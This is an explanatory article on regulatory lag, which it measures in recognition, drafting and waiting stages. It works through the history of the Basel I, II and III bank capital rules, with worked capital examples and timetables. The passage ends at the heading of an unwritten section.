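# How far financial rules lag the technology they govern, and what that implies for AI oversight

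## What regulatory lag is and how to measure it

Rules for banks and financial markets usually take effect years after the products and practices they govern have become common. For example, in the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks lost far more on the securities and derivatives they traded than the rules then required them to provide for. The Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that agrees standards for banks worldwide, published its final revision of those rules in January 2019, and its oversight body set 1 January 2023 as the start date. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the revision was in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025.

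Regulatory lag is the time between a technology or practice coming into wide use and a rule for it taking effect. Technology here means any tool, technique or method that extends what people can do, a definition that Bennett Moses (2007) borrows from Donald Schön in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of why new technology troubles the law. It covers a bank's statistical risk model as well as a machine. Bennett Moses adds that many new things need no legal response. The electric can opener, for example, required no legislation.

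*The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan's article for the American Academy of Actuaries, warns that AI systems can change so much while regulators draft rules that the rules are irrelevant when they take effect. Margan also gives two reasons why regulators wait on purpose. They have to weigh protection against growth, and an early rule may stifle a technology. They also need evidence of its risks, which builds up only once enough people use it, and some technologies die out before that. But control gets harder as use spreads, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it.

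### RegLag, law lag and the pacing problem

Two business-law scholars, John Bagby and Nizan Packin, call the delay "RegLag". Their post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Closing the "RegLag" Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, defines it as the time from the start of an activity that regulators later regulate until they announce or adopt a response. The journal version, *RegTech and Predictive Lawmaking* (Bagby and Packin, 2021), ends the delay at an "effective regulatory response". If the lag ends at adoption, it ended for the trading-loss rules in January 2019. If it ends when banks have to comply, it had not yet ended in more than half of the Basel Committee's jurisdictions in September 2025. Regulatory lag, as defined above, ends on the day the rule applies. It also starts later than RegLag, at wide use instead of first appearance.

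Writers on law and technology use "law lag" for cases where existing law cannot cope with a situation created by fast advances in information and communication technology. Bagby and Packin's term "RegLag" is broader, since it also covers delays in dealing with new kinds of wrongdoing not caused by technology. They list six obstacles: confusion over which agency should act and how, resistance to creating new agencies, missing legal authority, rivalry between regulators, Congress's unwillingness to regulate, and a lack of expertise. Five of the six concern who has the power or the will to act, so better technical knowledge alone would probably shorten the delay only a little.

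*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, describes the "pacing problem" as the notion that innovation increasingly outruns the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. That is a claim about a trend, whereas regulatory lag is a number of years. The lag could stay at ten years for every new technology while the pacing problem got worse, because more technological change would happen in those ten years than before.

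### How a financial rule comes about

Many of the slowest rules concern bank capital. A bank funds most of its lending with money it owes to others, mainly deposits and bonds. The rest is capital, which consists of the owners' money and certain long-term debt that takes losses before depositors do. A capital requirement is the minimum share of its risk-weighted assets that a bank must fund with capital, and the basic Basel minimum is 8%. Riskier assets get higher weights. At a risk weight of 100%, €100 million of loans requires at least €8 million of capital. At 35%, the same loans count as €35 million and require €2.8 million. With a supervisor's permission, some banks calculate these figures with their own statistical models, called internal models, so a rule about models can change how much money the owners have to put up.

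The Basel Committee writes the international version of such rules. Under its *Charter*, members decide by consensus, and the Committee must publish draft standards for public comment, normally for 90 days. Its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to writing each standard into their own law by an agreed date, and the standard does not bind a jurisdiction's banks until that jurisdiction has done so. The Committee also issues guidelines, which elaborate on standards, and descriptions of sound practice.

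Rulemaking rarely stops. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to its framework for the banks whose failure would do most damage to the world's financial system. The amendments address "window dressing", in which banks shrink their balance sheets around reporting dates to look less important. The same day, the Committee opened a consultation on the method behind the whole framework. Because a framework can have a final text and a new proposal at the same time, each date has to be assigned to a particular rule rather than to a framework.

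US agencies usually make rules through "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone, considers them, revises the draft and publishes a final rule with an effective date. According to Margan, regulators often spend many months or years drafting a proposal before they publish it, so the public record starts late. For minor and uncontroversial matters, an agency can skip the proposal and issue a "direct final rule", which takes effect unless somebody objects in time.

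After Congress passes a financial statute, agencies often still have to write the rules that implement it. The Dodd–Frank Act, the main US response to the 2007–09 crisis, required eleven agencies to carry out 243 separate rulemakings and 67 studies, according to *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, a summary of research from the European Corporate Governance Institute. Dating all of those rules to the day the statute passed would badly understate the lag.

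In the European Union, the Commission drafts a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree on one text. A regulation then applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to pass its own law, which adds another round of drafting. Firms may not have to comply until well after an EU law enters into force, and the compliance date is the one that matters for measuring lag. Much of the detail is set separately in technical standards, which EU supervisory authorities draft and the Commission adopts.

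Supervisory guidance states what a regulator regards as sound practice. US agencies can issue it without public notice or comment. A bank that departs from guidance does not break the law, though its examiners may press it to change. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that required analyses and the threat of lawsuits have made US rulemaking so burdensome that agencies increasingly avoid it and turn to guidance, which reduces transparency and accountability. Administrative lawyers call this "ossification" and still argue over how strong the effect is. Guidance also complicates comparisons of speed, because an agency can publish it in finished form and expect banks to follow it at once. It may therefore look much faster than a binding rule simply because it goes through fewer stages.

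### Six dates and the lags between them

Six dates are enough to describe how a rule came about. The right-hand column lists them for an invented rule on loans that software approves without a loan officer.

| Date | What happens | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | The technology or practice becomes common among the firms concerned | January 2010 |
| First formal proposal | A body with the power to make the rule publishes a draft or consultation | July 2014 |
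| Final text | That body publishes the finished wording | January 2017 |
| First announced start | The start date that the body gives with the final text | January 2019 |
| Actual start | Firms first have to comply | January 2021 |
| Full strength | The last step of any phase-in takes effect | January 2024 |

The recognition lag runs from wide use to the first formal proposal, here four and a half years. The drafting lag runs from that proposal to the final text, here two and a half years. The waiting lag runs from the final text to the actual start, here four years. Together they make up the regulatory lag:

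4.5 + 2.5 + 4 = 11 years

Half of the waiting lag in this example is slippage, the delay from moving the start date later than first announced. If the regulator had kept to January 2019, the regulatory lag would have been nine years. A phase-in can delay full protection further. Suppose the rule makes lenders fund 2% of such loans with capital from January 2021, and the figure rises by two percentage points each January until it reaches 8% in 2024. The phase-in adds nothing to the regulatory lag because the rule applies from 2021, but borrowers and depositors wait 14 years for full protection.

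Splitting the total lag shows where the time went. Studies of how long agencies take to make rules usually measure from the proposal, so they capture the drafting lag and miss the rest. The waiting lag gives banks time to rebuild their systems, and they need a deadline to plan around. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that the latest American version of the Basel rules came without a deadline, and that risk teams would struggle to secure resources for the work until they had one.

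Another interval, the revision interval, is the time between one version of a rule or guidance and the next. A regulator may deal with a technology promptly and then leave the text unchanged for fifteen years while the technology changes. The rule would then be out of date even though the regulatory lag was short.

### Where the measurement gets difficult

The date of wide use is the least certain of the six. Nobody records the day a practice becomes common, and the first experiment, the first paying customer and general adoption can be many years apart. The best available substitute is a measure recorded at the time, such as a share of trading or a number of banks, with a range around the date. In the invented example, moving the start by three years in either direction changes the regulatory lag from 11 years to 8 or 14. This error affects only the recognition lag, because the dates for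 the drafting and waiting lags come from published documents.

Financial firms also adapt their products to the rules. According to research summarised by ECGI, finance tends to evolve in ways that reduce compliance costs, which pushes activity beyond the reach of existing rules. A rule that ends one lag may therefore start another by encouraging a new practice to spread. Products can also change while a rule is being made. In *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity*, Zhang (2025) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance contrasts daily product updates with legislation that takes years, and warns that some products may mature and retire before the framework for them is ready.

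Bennett Moses has a more basic objection to the picture of law trailing behind technology, which is that it treats both as being at measurable stages of progress on the same path. She argues that new technology causes four kinds of legal trouble: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, existing rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose original justification has disappeared. Making a special law produces a clear series of dates, but a court that settles an uncertainty or a regulator that reinterprets an old rule may leave no proposal or start date. Counting years therefore works best for purpose-built rules and can miss the rest of the legal response.

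Dickinson goes further, arguing that general law on fraud, negligence and contract applies to a new technology from its first day, so in many cases no new rule is missing and there is no lag to measure. This is persuasive for deception by chatbot, which fraud law already covers, but much less so for bank capital, because no general legal duty determines how much of its own money a bank must use to fund its loans.

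Dickinson's own case study shows that a rule can also come too early. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 with hackers in mind, before most people had a computer at work, and widened it in 1996 to cover practically any machine connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could invoke it over breaches of workplace computer policies until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. If regulatory lag is measured from when a technology comes into wide use, the lag here was negative, yet the law fitted badly for decades.

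A list of only finished rules makes regulation look quicker and more reliable than it is, because it leaves out every practice that regulators considered and dropped, or never noticed. Proposals that go nowhere also distort the record. Dickinson cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal bills on AI in a single two-year Congress. Counting the first of them as the first formal proposal would make the recognition lag look short, even though no rule was any closer. For legislation, the sensible date for the first formal proposal is that of the bill or official draft that became the law.

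Some rules are still unfinished. The Basel Committee completed most of the final part of Basel III, its reforms after the 2007–09 crisis, in December 2017. US agencies proposed their version in 2023, then replaced it with three new proposals in March 2026, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) recounts. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The US delay since the international text is therefore almost nine years so far. Statisticians call such a figure censored because the true value exceeds it by an unknown amount. The 2023 proposal still counts as the first formal proposal, even though the agencies withdrew it, because restarting the count in 2026 would leave out the time spent on the first attempt.

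Leaving out unfinished rules, known as censored cases, makes the average lag look too short, because the slowest rules are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose three finished rules took 6, 8 and 10 years, and two others are still unfinished after 12 and 15. The finished rules average 8 years. Including the other two at their current ages raises the average to 10.2, which is still too low because their lags are still growing. The median, the middle value of the five, is 10 however long the last two take. The median is therefore reliable with unfinished rules as long as more than half the cases are complete and the unfinished ones have already run past the middle value.

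The same reasoning helps when one standard takes effect on different dates in different places. Over the year to September 2025, the final Basel III rules took effect in more than 40% of member jurisdictions, bringing the share applying the new credit-risk rules to around 80%. The middle jurisdiction must therefore have started during that year, about two to three years after the agreed date of January 2023. The middle jurisdiction's delay could not yet be calculated for the rules on market risk, the risk of trading losses, because fewer than half of jurisdictions had started applying them.

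A single jurisdiction can also have several start dates. The Basel Committee noted that EU banks' first results under their final Basel III rules left out market risk. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, a Risk.net article, reported that in September 2025 seven jurisdictions had not even drafted rules for at least one of the revised standards. A later Basel Committee update put implementation of the market risk standards at just over 40% of jurisdictions, and said that almost all members had announced that banks must apply the final standards by April 2027.

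## Basel II and banks' own risk models

Basel II, the capital standards that the Basel Committee published in June 2004, let banks calculate much of their capital requirement from their own estimates of risk. Large banks had been making such estimates internally since the 1990s, but the 1988 standards then in force hardly used them.

### The 1988 accord and how banks outgrew it

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set out the rules now called Basel I. They gave every asset a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A loan to the government of a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a weight of 0%, a home mortgage 50% and a loan to a private company 100%. By the end of 1992, banks needed capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A loan to a private company therefore required capital of at least 8%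 of its value, whether the company was sound or close to failure.

These rules were simple, and the Committee admitted that the weights rested on "broad-brush judgements". It published its proposal in December 1987 and the final text seven months later, in July 1988.

Trading desks were the first to move beyond the accord, which made no general provision for losses from falling market prices. Its capital requirement dealt with credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not repay. Banks measured market losses with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, chosen probability over a set period. If a portfolio's one-day value-at-risk is €10 million at 99% confidence, its owner should lose more than €10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. According to the Basel Committee's own history, it added a requirement for market risk in January 1996, effective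 at the end of 1997. For the first time, banks could use internal models to calculate a capital requirement.

The rules for lending took much longer to change. Banks were building credit risk models, which estimate how many borrowers might default in a bad year and how much the bank would lose. A bank with such a model could see that the 8 percent capital requirement was far more than its safest corporate loans needed and less than its riskiest ones did. This gave it a reason to keep the risky loans and move the safe ones off its books.

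Securitisation let a bank cut its capital requirement while keeping most of the risk. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans to sound companies. It sells them to a separate company, which pays by issuing bonds, and the bank keeps a slice of 2 that absorbs the first losses. Even if the bank has to fund that whole slice with capital, its requirement falls from 8 to 2. Losses on loans this safe would rarely exceed 2, so the bank still bears nearly all the risk. Banks could also avoid capital requirements by offering short credit lines, because the 1988 accord required no capital for a promise to lend that lasted a year or less.

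In June 1999 the Committee proposed to replace the accord. Claes Norgren, the Swedish regulator in charge of the review, said in the Basel Committee's *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* (1999) that the capital ratio was sometimes no longer a good indicator of a bank's condition. The Committee considered using banks' full credit models but judged that there was too little data to check them. It turned instead to the internal credit ratings that banks already gave their borrowers.

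### A loan of 100 under both sets of rules

Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the "foundation" version, regulators supply the other main inputs. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. A formula set by the Committee turns these inputs into a capital requirement.

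The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning. A lender expects some losses every year and covers them through interest and provisions, so capital is for losses above that average. The formula sets capital high enough that, in theory, losses exceed it only once in a thousand years. To do this it converts the average default probability, PD, into the probability in a very bad year:

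bad-year PD = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy. For companies, the Committee set R from 12% for the riskiest to 24% for the safest.

The calculation below is for a loan of 100 with two and a half years to run. It assumes that the bank loses 45% of the loan if the borrower defaults, which is the figure the Committee set for ordinary unsecured loans.

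| | Safe borrower | Risky borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default, average year | 0.03% | 5% |
| Probability of default, very bad year | 1.4% | 28.4% |
| Loss in the very bad year | 0.62 | 12.80 |
| Minus the loss in an average year | 0.01 | 2.25 |
| Loss that capital must cover | 0.61 | 10.55 |
| Multiplied by a maturity adjustment | 1.906 | 1.136 |
| **Capital under Basel II** | **1.16** | **11.99** |
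| **Capital under the 1988 accord** | **8** | **8** |

The maturity adjustment is larger for the safe borrower because a sound company can deteriorate further before it repays. The results match the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which lists weights of 14.44% and 149.86% for these two borrowers.

The capital requirement fell by about 85% for the safe loan and rose by half for the risky one. Banks therefore had much less reason to sell safe loans just to save capital. The Committee planned to multiply the results by a single factor, which it estimated at 1.06 in 2004, to keep overall capital at about its old level.

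Even this formula was simpler than the best models of the time. Its result for a loan depends only on that loan, so a bank that lends only to property developers faces the same charge on a given loan as one that spreads its lending across the economy. More advanced models took the rest of the portfolio into account, but the Committee deliberately chose the simpler approach because it thought doing so was too complex for most banks and supervisors.

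### Why the start date kept moving

The 1999 proposal had no start date. The Committee's later announcements gave these:

| Announcement | Final text due | Start |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | End of 2001 | 2004 |
| June 2001 | 2002 | 2005 |
| July 2002 | End of 2003 | End of 2006 |
| October 2003 | Mid-2004 | No date given |
| May 2004 | June 2004 | End of 2006, or end of 2007 for the advanced approaches |

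The Basel Committee's second consultation paper, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), set a timetable that the industry thought too short. One bank lawyer, quoted in GlobalCapital's *Not So Fast, Banks Tell Basel On Risk Capital Plan*, said that studying the document was "like trying to get your arms around Jello". The Committee received more than 250 comments. In its *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), published that June, it conceded that the internal-ratings formula demanded too much capital to attract banks and that loans to small businesses needed gentler treatment. It also accepted that 20% was too high a share of capital to assign to operational risk, meaning losses from failed systems, staff errors or disasters. The Committee moved the start to 2005 while it reworked the numbers.

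The next delay came from a change in the order of work. The Committee had planned to run an impact study, in which banks apply a draft to their own books and report the result, at the same time as its third consultation. In December 2001 it decided to do the study first, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress towards completion of the new Basel Capital Accord* (2001). The study then ran late. In early 2002, *Risk* magazine's *Survey delay puts Basel II timetable under further strain* reported that the study was 95% complete and that one of the main obstacles was how to treat securitised assets. Securitisation had also done much to undermine the old accord.

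In July 2002 the Basel Committee (2002) settled on the end of 2006 as the start date for Basel II, three years after it planned to finish the text, so that banks and supervisors could build their systems. Banks using internal ratings also had to calculate their capital requirements under both the old and new rules for a year before that date.

The third consultation opened in April 2003 and drew over 200 comments. The proposals still required capital for average losses as well as exceptional ones, although banks already cover average losses in other ways. At a meeting in Madrid in October, members agreed to take average losses out of the formula, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2003). For the risky borrower above, that removed 2.25 from the calculation. Members also reopened the treatment of securitisation and credit cards, and the final text slipped by about six months. The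 last postponement added a year of trial calculations for the most advanced approaches, according to the Basel Committee's *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals*.

This consultation changed the numbers much more than the structure. Lall argues in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that large banks influence drafts early because regulators need their expertise, and that the work already put into a draft then makes it hard to abandon. Basel II is one of Lall's main cases. The three-part structure of 1999 and the use of internal ratings both survived, which fits this explanation. The Madrid decision fits less well, because it changed a basic principle of the formula four years into the process.

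All four changes to the timetable came before the final text, so they count as drafting lag, not slippage. A bank that planned in 2001 for a 2004 start would still have faced a three-year delay.

### Europe applies the rules and America runs a trial

The EU wrote Basel II into law with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* of 14 June 2006. The directive applied from January 2007, and the advanced approaches followed in January 2008, as the Basel Committee had planned.

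The four US federal banking agencies first asked for comments on Basel II in August 2003, intending to require only the advanced approaches, and only of the largest banks. A fourth impact study then suggested that required capital would fall sharply at many of those banks. Ho's *Timetable chaos* reports that the United States decided in September 2005 to delay Basel II by a year, and that senators from states where most banks operate locally were alarmed. Those local banks would have stayed on the old rules while their largest competitors needed less capital.

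The agencies published a formal proposal in September 2006 but disagreed over the details until July 2007. Their compromise, announced by the Federal Reserve (2007), let a bank's capital requirement fall by no more than 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third. The final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), took up 158 pages of the Federal Register on 7 December 2007. It took effect on 1 April 2008 and was compulsory for banks with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure.

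A bank could not simply start using it. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement* (2008) describes the steps:

1. The bank's board had to approve an implementation plan by 1 October 2008.
2. The bank then began a "parallel run". It still had to meet the old requirement, but it also calculated the new one and reported the figures to its supervisor in confidence.
3. The run had to last at least four consecutive quarters, and a quarter might not count if the supervisor found the bank's systems unsatisfactory.
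4. After approval, the bank went through three periods of at least a year each, in which its requirement could fall no lower than 95%, 90% and then 85% of the old figure.

A bank that did everything promptly could have finished the parallel run in spring 2009. Banks' plans had to aim to start the first of the three periods by April 2011, though supervisors could extend that deadline.

The first banks left the trial on 21 February 2014, almost six years after the rule took effect. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014) announced the approval of eight groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They began reporting official ratios under the new method in the second quarter. Wells Fargo followed a year later, and A&O Shearman's *US Banking Agencies Approve Bank of America to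 Begin Using Advanced Approaches* (2015) records Bank of America's approval in September 2015. The American subsidiaries of HSBC, MUFG and TD had permission to opt out altogether.

The Basel Committee had already agreed Basel III in December 2010. US regulators adopted their version in July 2013 and required the largest banks to meet the minimum ratios under both the advanced method and the general rules. The advanced method could therefore raise a bank's requirement but no longer lower it, which removed the main financial reason to finish the trial quickly. Smaller American banks never used Basel II. The agencies proposed a simpler version for them but did not adopt it, and according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the 2013 rules replaced a regime still based on a modified Basel I.

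### The crisis and the repair of 2009

When the financial crisis began in the summer of 2007, EU banks were in their first year under Basel II and no American bank had started using it. Banks had bought most of the loss-making assets under the 1988 accord and its 1996 amendment, so Basel II can hardly have caused the losses. But the crisis showed that the new rules were already out of date in the areas where banks lost most.

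One problem was that the Basel Committee had set out to keep total capital about the same, and banks turned out to have far too little. Basel II also didn't limit total borrowing or require banks to keep enough cash for a period of stress. The Committee later named excessive borrowing and inadequate liquidity among banks' main weaknesses going into the crisis.

The trading rules were older still, because Basel II kept the 1996 value-at-risk method. A model fed with prices from the calm years before 2007 produced a low estimate of possible losses, so the bank needed little capital just before prices collapsed. The method also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge its positions within ten trading days, but in 2007 and 2008 many mortgage-backed securities had no buyers for months.

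Securitisation had also changed, and by 2006 banks were buying large amounts of bonds backed by slices of other securitisations. A modest rise in defaults could wipe out investors in even the top-rated bonds. Basel II's standardised approach gave those top-rated bonds a risk weight of 20%, the same as ordinary securitisations with that rating, so a bank needed 1.6 of capital for every 100 it invested in them.

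In July 2009 the Committee published a package of fixes that became known as Basel 2.5. It doubled that weight to 40%. It also required banks to calculate a second value-at-risk figure from a year of severe market stress and add it to the ordinary one, and to hold capital against defaults and downgrades among the securities they traded. The Committee had put the package out for consultation in January 2009, so drafting took about six months, compared with five years for Basel II.

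The crisis had made drafting the repairs much faster, but putting them into effect still took years. The Committee first asked banks to comply by the end of 2010, then in June 2010 moved the date to the end of 2011. The EU met the later date. The American rules did not take effect until January 2013, partly because the Dodd–Frank Act had barred US agencies from relying on credit ratings, which the Basel text used throughout. The waiting lag was therefore about two and a half years in the EU and three and a half in the United States.

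### Dates and lags

For Basel II, wide use of banks' own models probably began between 1994, when the Committee set up a task force on them, and April 1999, when it published a review of banks' credit models. The table uses mid-1997. Using 1994 instead would add three years to each total, and using 1999 would subtract two.

Both rows use the Committee's June 1999 proposal as the first formal proposal, since both laws put its standard into effect. Counting from the US consultation of August 2003 would move four years from the drafting lag to the recognition lag and leave the US total unchanged. The US start date is the quarter in which the new method first affected a bank's official ratios. Since the US rule covered only the advanced approaches, the fairest comparison is with the EU's start for those approaches in January 2008, which gives a European total of 10.5 years.

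| | Wide use | First formal proposal | Final text | First announced start | Actual start | Full strength | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About 1997 | June 1999 | June 2006 | January 2007 | January 2007 | Planned for 2010, then extended | 2 years | 7 years | 0.5 years (no slippage) | **9.5 years** |
| US | About 1997 | June 1999 | December 2007 | By April 2011 | April 2014 | Never as designed: the general rules remain a minimum | 2 years | 8.5 years | 6.3 years (3 of slippage) | **16.8 years** |

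## Basel III and its moving start dates

Basel III consists of two packages of bank rules agreed by the Basel Committee. The first, of December 2010, required banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money and keep more assets that they could quickly turn into cash. Its capital rules started in the EU and the United States in January 2014. The second, of December 2017, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using internal models. It was originally due to start in January 2022, but in early December 2026 it was still not law in the United States.

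### More capital, in yearly steps

In September 2009 the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee promised proposals by the end of that year, final figures by the end of 2010, and a phase-in that would not hold back the economic recovery. These promises appear in *Comprehensive response to the global banking crisis*, a press release from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee's secretariat. The Committee met both deadlines, publishing its proposals in December 2009, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq (2010), and the final text a year later. Basel II had taken five years to reach that stage.

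The main change was to core capital, or common equity, which is what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Under the old rules core capital had to equal only 2% of risk-weighted assets. Banks met the rest of the 8% requirement largely with forms of debt, some of which absorbed no losses in the crisis as long as the bank stayed open. BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) gives the new minimum as 4.5%, plus a "conservation buffer" of 2.5%. A bank may run the buffer down in a bad year, but the closer it gets to the minimum, the less it may pay out in dividends and bonuses. National authorities can add a further, countercyclical buffer when lending grows too fast.

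Both parts rose in steps, each on 1 January. The table includes the liquidity coverage ratio, a separate rule about cash.

| Year (all figures in %) | Minimum core capital ratio | Conservation buffer | Core capital including buffer | Share of required deductions made | Liquidity coverage ratio, 2010 plan | Liquidity coverage ratio, 2013 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5 | – | 3.5 | – | – | – |
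| 2014 | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | 20 | – | – |
| 2015 | 4.5 | – | 4.5 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 2016 | 4.5 | 0.625 | 5.125 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| 2017 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 5.75 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 2018 | 4.5 | 1.875 | 6.375 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Basel III phased in a stricter definition of core capital. Each year, banks had to deduct a growing share of certain assets that are worth little when a bank is in trouble, such as tax credits it can use only against future profits. The real requirement therefore rose faster than the required ratios did.

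The phase-in gave banks time to build capital out of profits. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and core capital at the old minimum of €2 billion would eventually need €7 billion. If the full requirement had applied in January 2013, the bank would have had 28 months from the announcement to find the extra €5 billion, or more than €2 billion a year. It would probably have had to sell shares in a weak market or cut its lending. Spread over the eight years to 2019, the increase came to about €600 million a year.

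By June 2015, every large international bank in the Basel Committee's regular survey met the full 7%, three and a half years before the Committee required it. One likely reason is that investors could compare each bank with the 2019 figure as soon as the Committee announced it, and banks that fell short looked weak.

The Basel Committee wanted its members to start applying Basel III on 1 January 2013, but the EU did not publish its law until June 2013, and US agencies adopted their rules in July. EU banks and the largest American banks had to comply from January 2014, and other American banks from January 2015.

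### A softer liquidity rule

A bank can have enough capital and still fail because it runs out of cash. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirement in 2007 but depended on short-term borrowing from other financial firms. When they stopped lending, it had to turn to the Bank of England. The liquidity coverage ratio addresses this by making a bank keep enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress:

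liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days of stress

If depositors and lenders would withdraw €60 billion in such a month and the bank would collect €20 billion, its net outflow is €40 billion. At a required ratio of 100%, it needs €40 billion of liquid assets.

The December 2010 text required the full 100% from January 2015. Banks criticised it as overly stringent, and in 2011 the Committee announced that it would review the rule, according to Mondaq. The revised standard, set out in BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard* (2013), counted more kinds of assets as liquid, including some shares, lower-rated company bonds and mortgage-backed securities. It also changed the assumptions about how much money would flow in and out, generally in the banks' favour. The required ratio now began at 60% in 2015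 and reached 100% only in 2019, so the bank in the example needed €24 billion in 2015 instead of €40 billion, even before the easier definitions. Mervyn King, who chaired the oversight body, said the phased timetable would keep the rule from hindering banks' ability to finance a recovery.

Riksbank's *New Basel Committee agreement on LCR* points out that the starting date of January 2015 did not change, so this does not count as slippage, although full protection moved back by four years. The two largest jurisdictions went faster. American banks had to reach a 100% LCR by January 2017 and EU banks by January 2018.

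A second liquidity rule, the net stable funding ratio, makes banks match long-term loans with funding that is unlikely to disappear within a year. The Committee set a start date of January 2018, but the EU and the United States both started it in mid-2021, about three and a half years late.

### A limit on internal models

The 2017 package dealt with a problem that Basel II had created. BIS reported that the Basel Committee was already examining in 2012 whether banks' own risk weights were comparable. In a study published the next year, the committee had large banks assess the same set of borrowers. Their models differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, so two banks with identical loans could report quite different ratios.

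The Committee first proposed a new limit, the "output floor", in December 2014 and agreed it three years later. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standardised approach, a fixed set of risk weights that the Committee provides. The total it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the standardised total.

A bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised approach and €50 billion under its own models would need €4 billion of capital without a floor (8% of €50 billion). With the 72.5% floor, it must use €72.5 billion, so it needs €5.8 billion. Using its own models can still lower a bank's capital requirement, but by no more than 27.5% from the standardised level.

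The effect is largest for banks with very safe borrowers. In the Basel II example, the formula gave a requirement of 1.16 for a safe loan of 100. A bank that made only loans like that one would need 5.8 for each if the companies had no credit rating, because the standardised approach generally gives unrated companies a weight of 100%. Many European companies have no rating, and until the end of 2032 the EU lets banks use a weight of 65% for unrated companies that their own models rate as safe. This lowers the requirement for the same loan to 3.77.

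The floor has its own phase-in, and its start has moved as well. Each percentage applies from 1 January.

| Output floor, % | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 2017 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Basel Committee, 2020 | – | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| EU | – | – | – | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72.5 |
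| UK | – | – | – | – | – | 60 | 65 | 70 | 72.5 |

The EU's relief may continue past its end date. In November, *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compared options for reform, including making the relief permanent. Of these, that option would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033, when the relief is due to have ended.

### New rules for trading losses

The rules on trading losses belong to the same final stage of Basel III but have a longer history. Basel 2.5, a 2009 package of emergency fixes, left the basic method from 1996 in place. In May 2012 the Committee first proposed replacing that method, in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB).

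One change replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall as the measure of risk. Value-at-risk is the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, but it doesn't measure how large the losses are on those rare days. Suppose two trading desks each have 1,000 days of results. On their ten worst days, the first desk loses €12 million a day and the second loses €100 million a day. On the next 15 worst days, both lose €9 million a day. Value-at-risk at 99% is €9 million for both, because each exceeds that loss on ten days in a thousand. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days, here the worst 25, so it is €10.2 million for the first desk and €45.4 million for the second.

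The new rules also drop the assumption that a bank can sell or hedge every position within ten trading days. The period now ranges from 10 to 120 days, depending on the type of asset. Banks also need permission to use models for each trading desk, which they get by showing that the models explain the desk's actual profits and losses. A desk that fails has to use the standardised approach. The systems for this are expensive to build, because a bank needs years of price data for thousands of risk factors and has to run the standardised calculation for every desk, even those that use models.

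The Committee published a final version in January 2016 with a start date of January 2019. In December 2017 it moved the start to January 2022, the same date as the output floor and the rest of the final stage of Basel III. It published a revised text in January 2019. In March 2020, as the pandemic took hold, the Committee's oversight body postponed the whole stage by a year, to January 2023, to free banks and supervisors for more urgent work.

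### Why Europe and Britain waited

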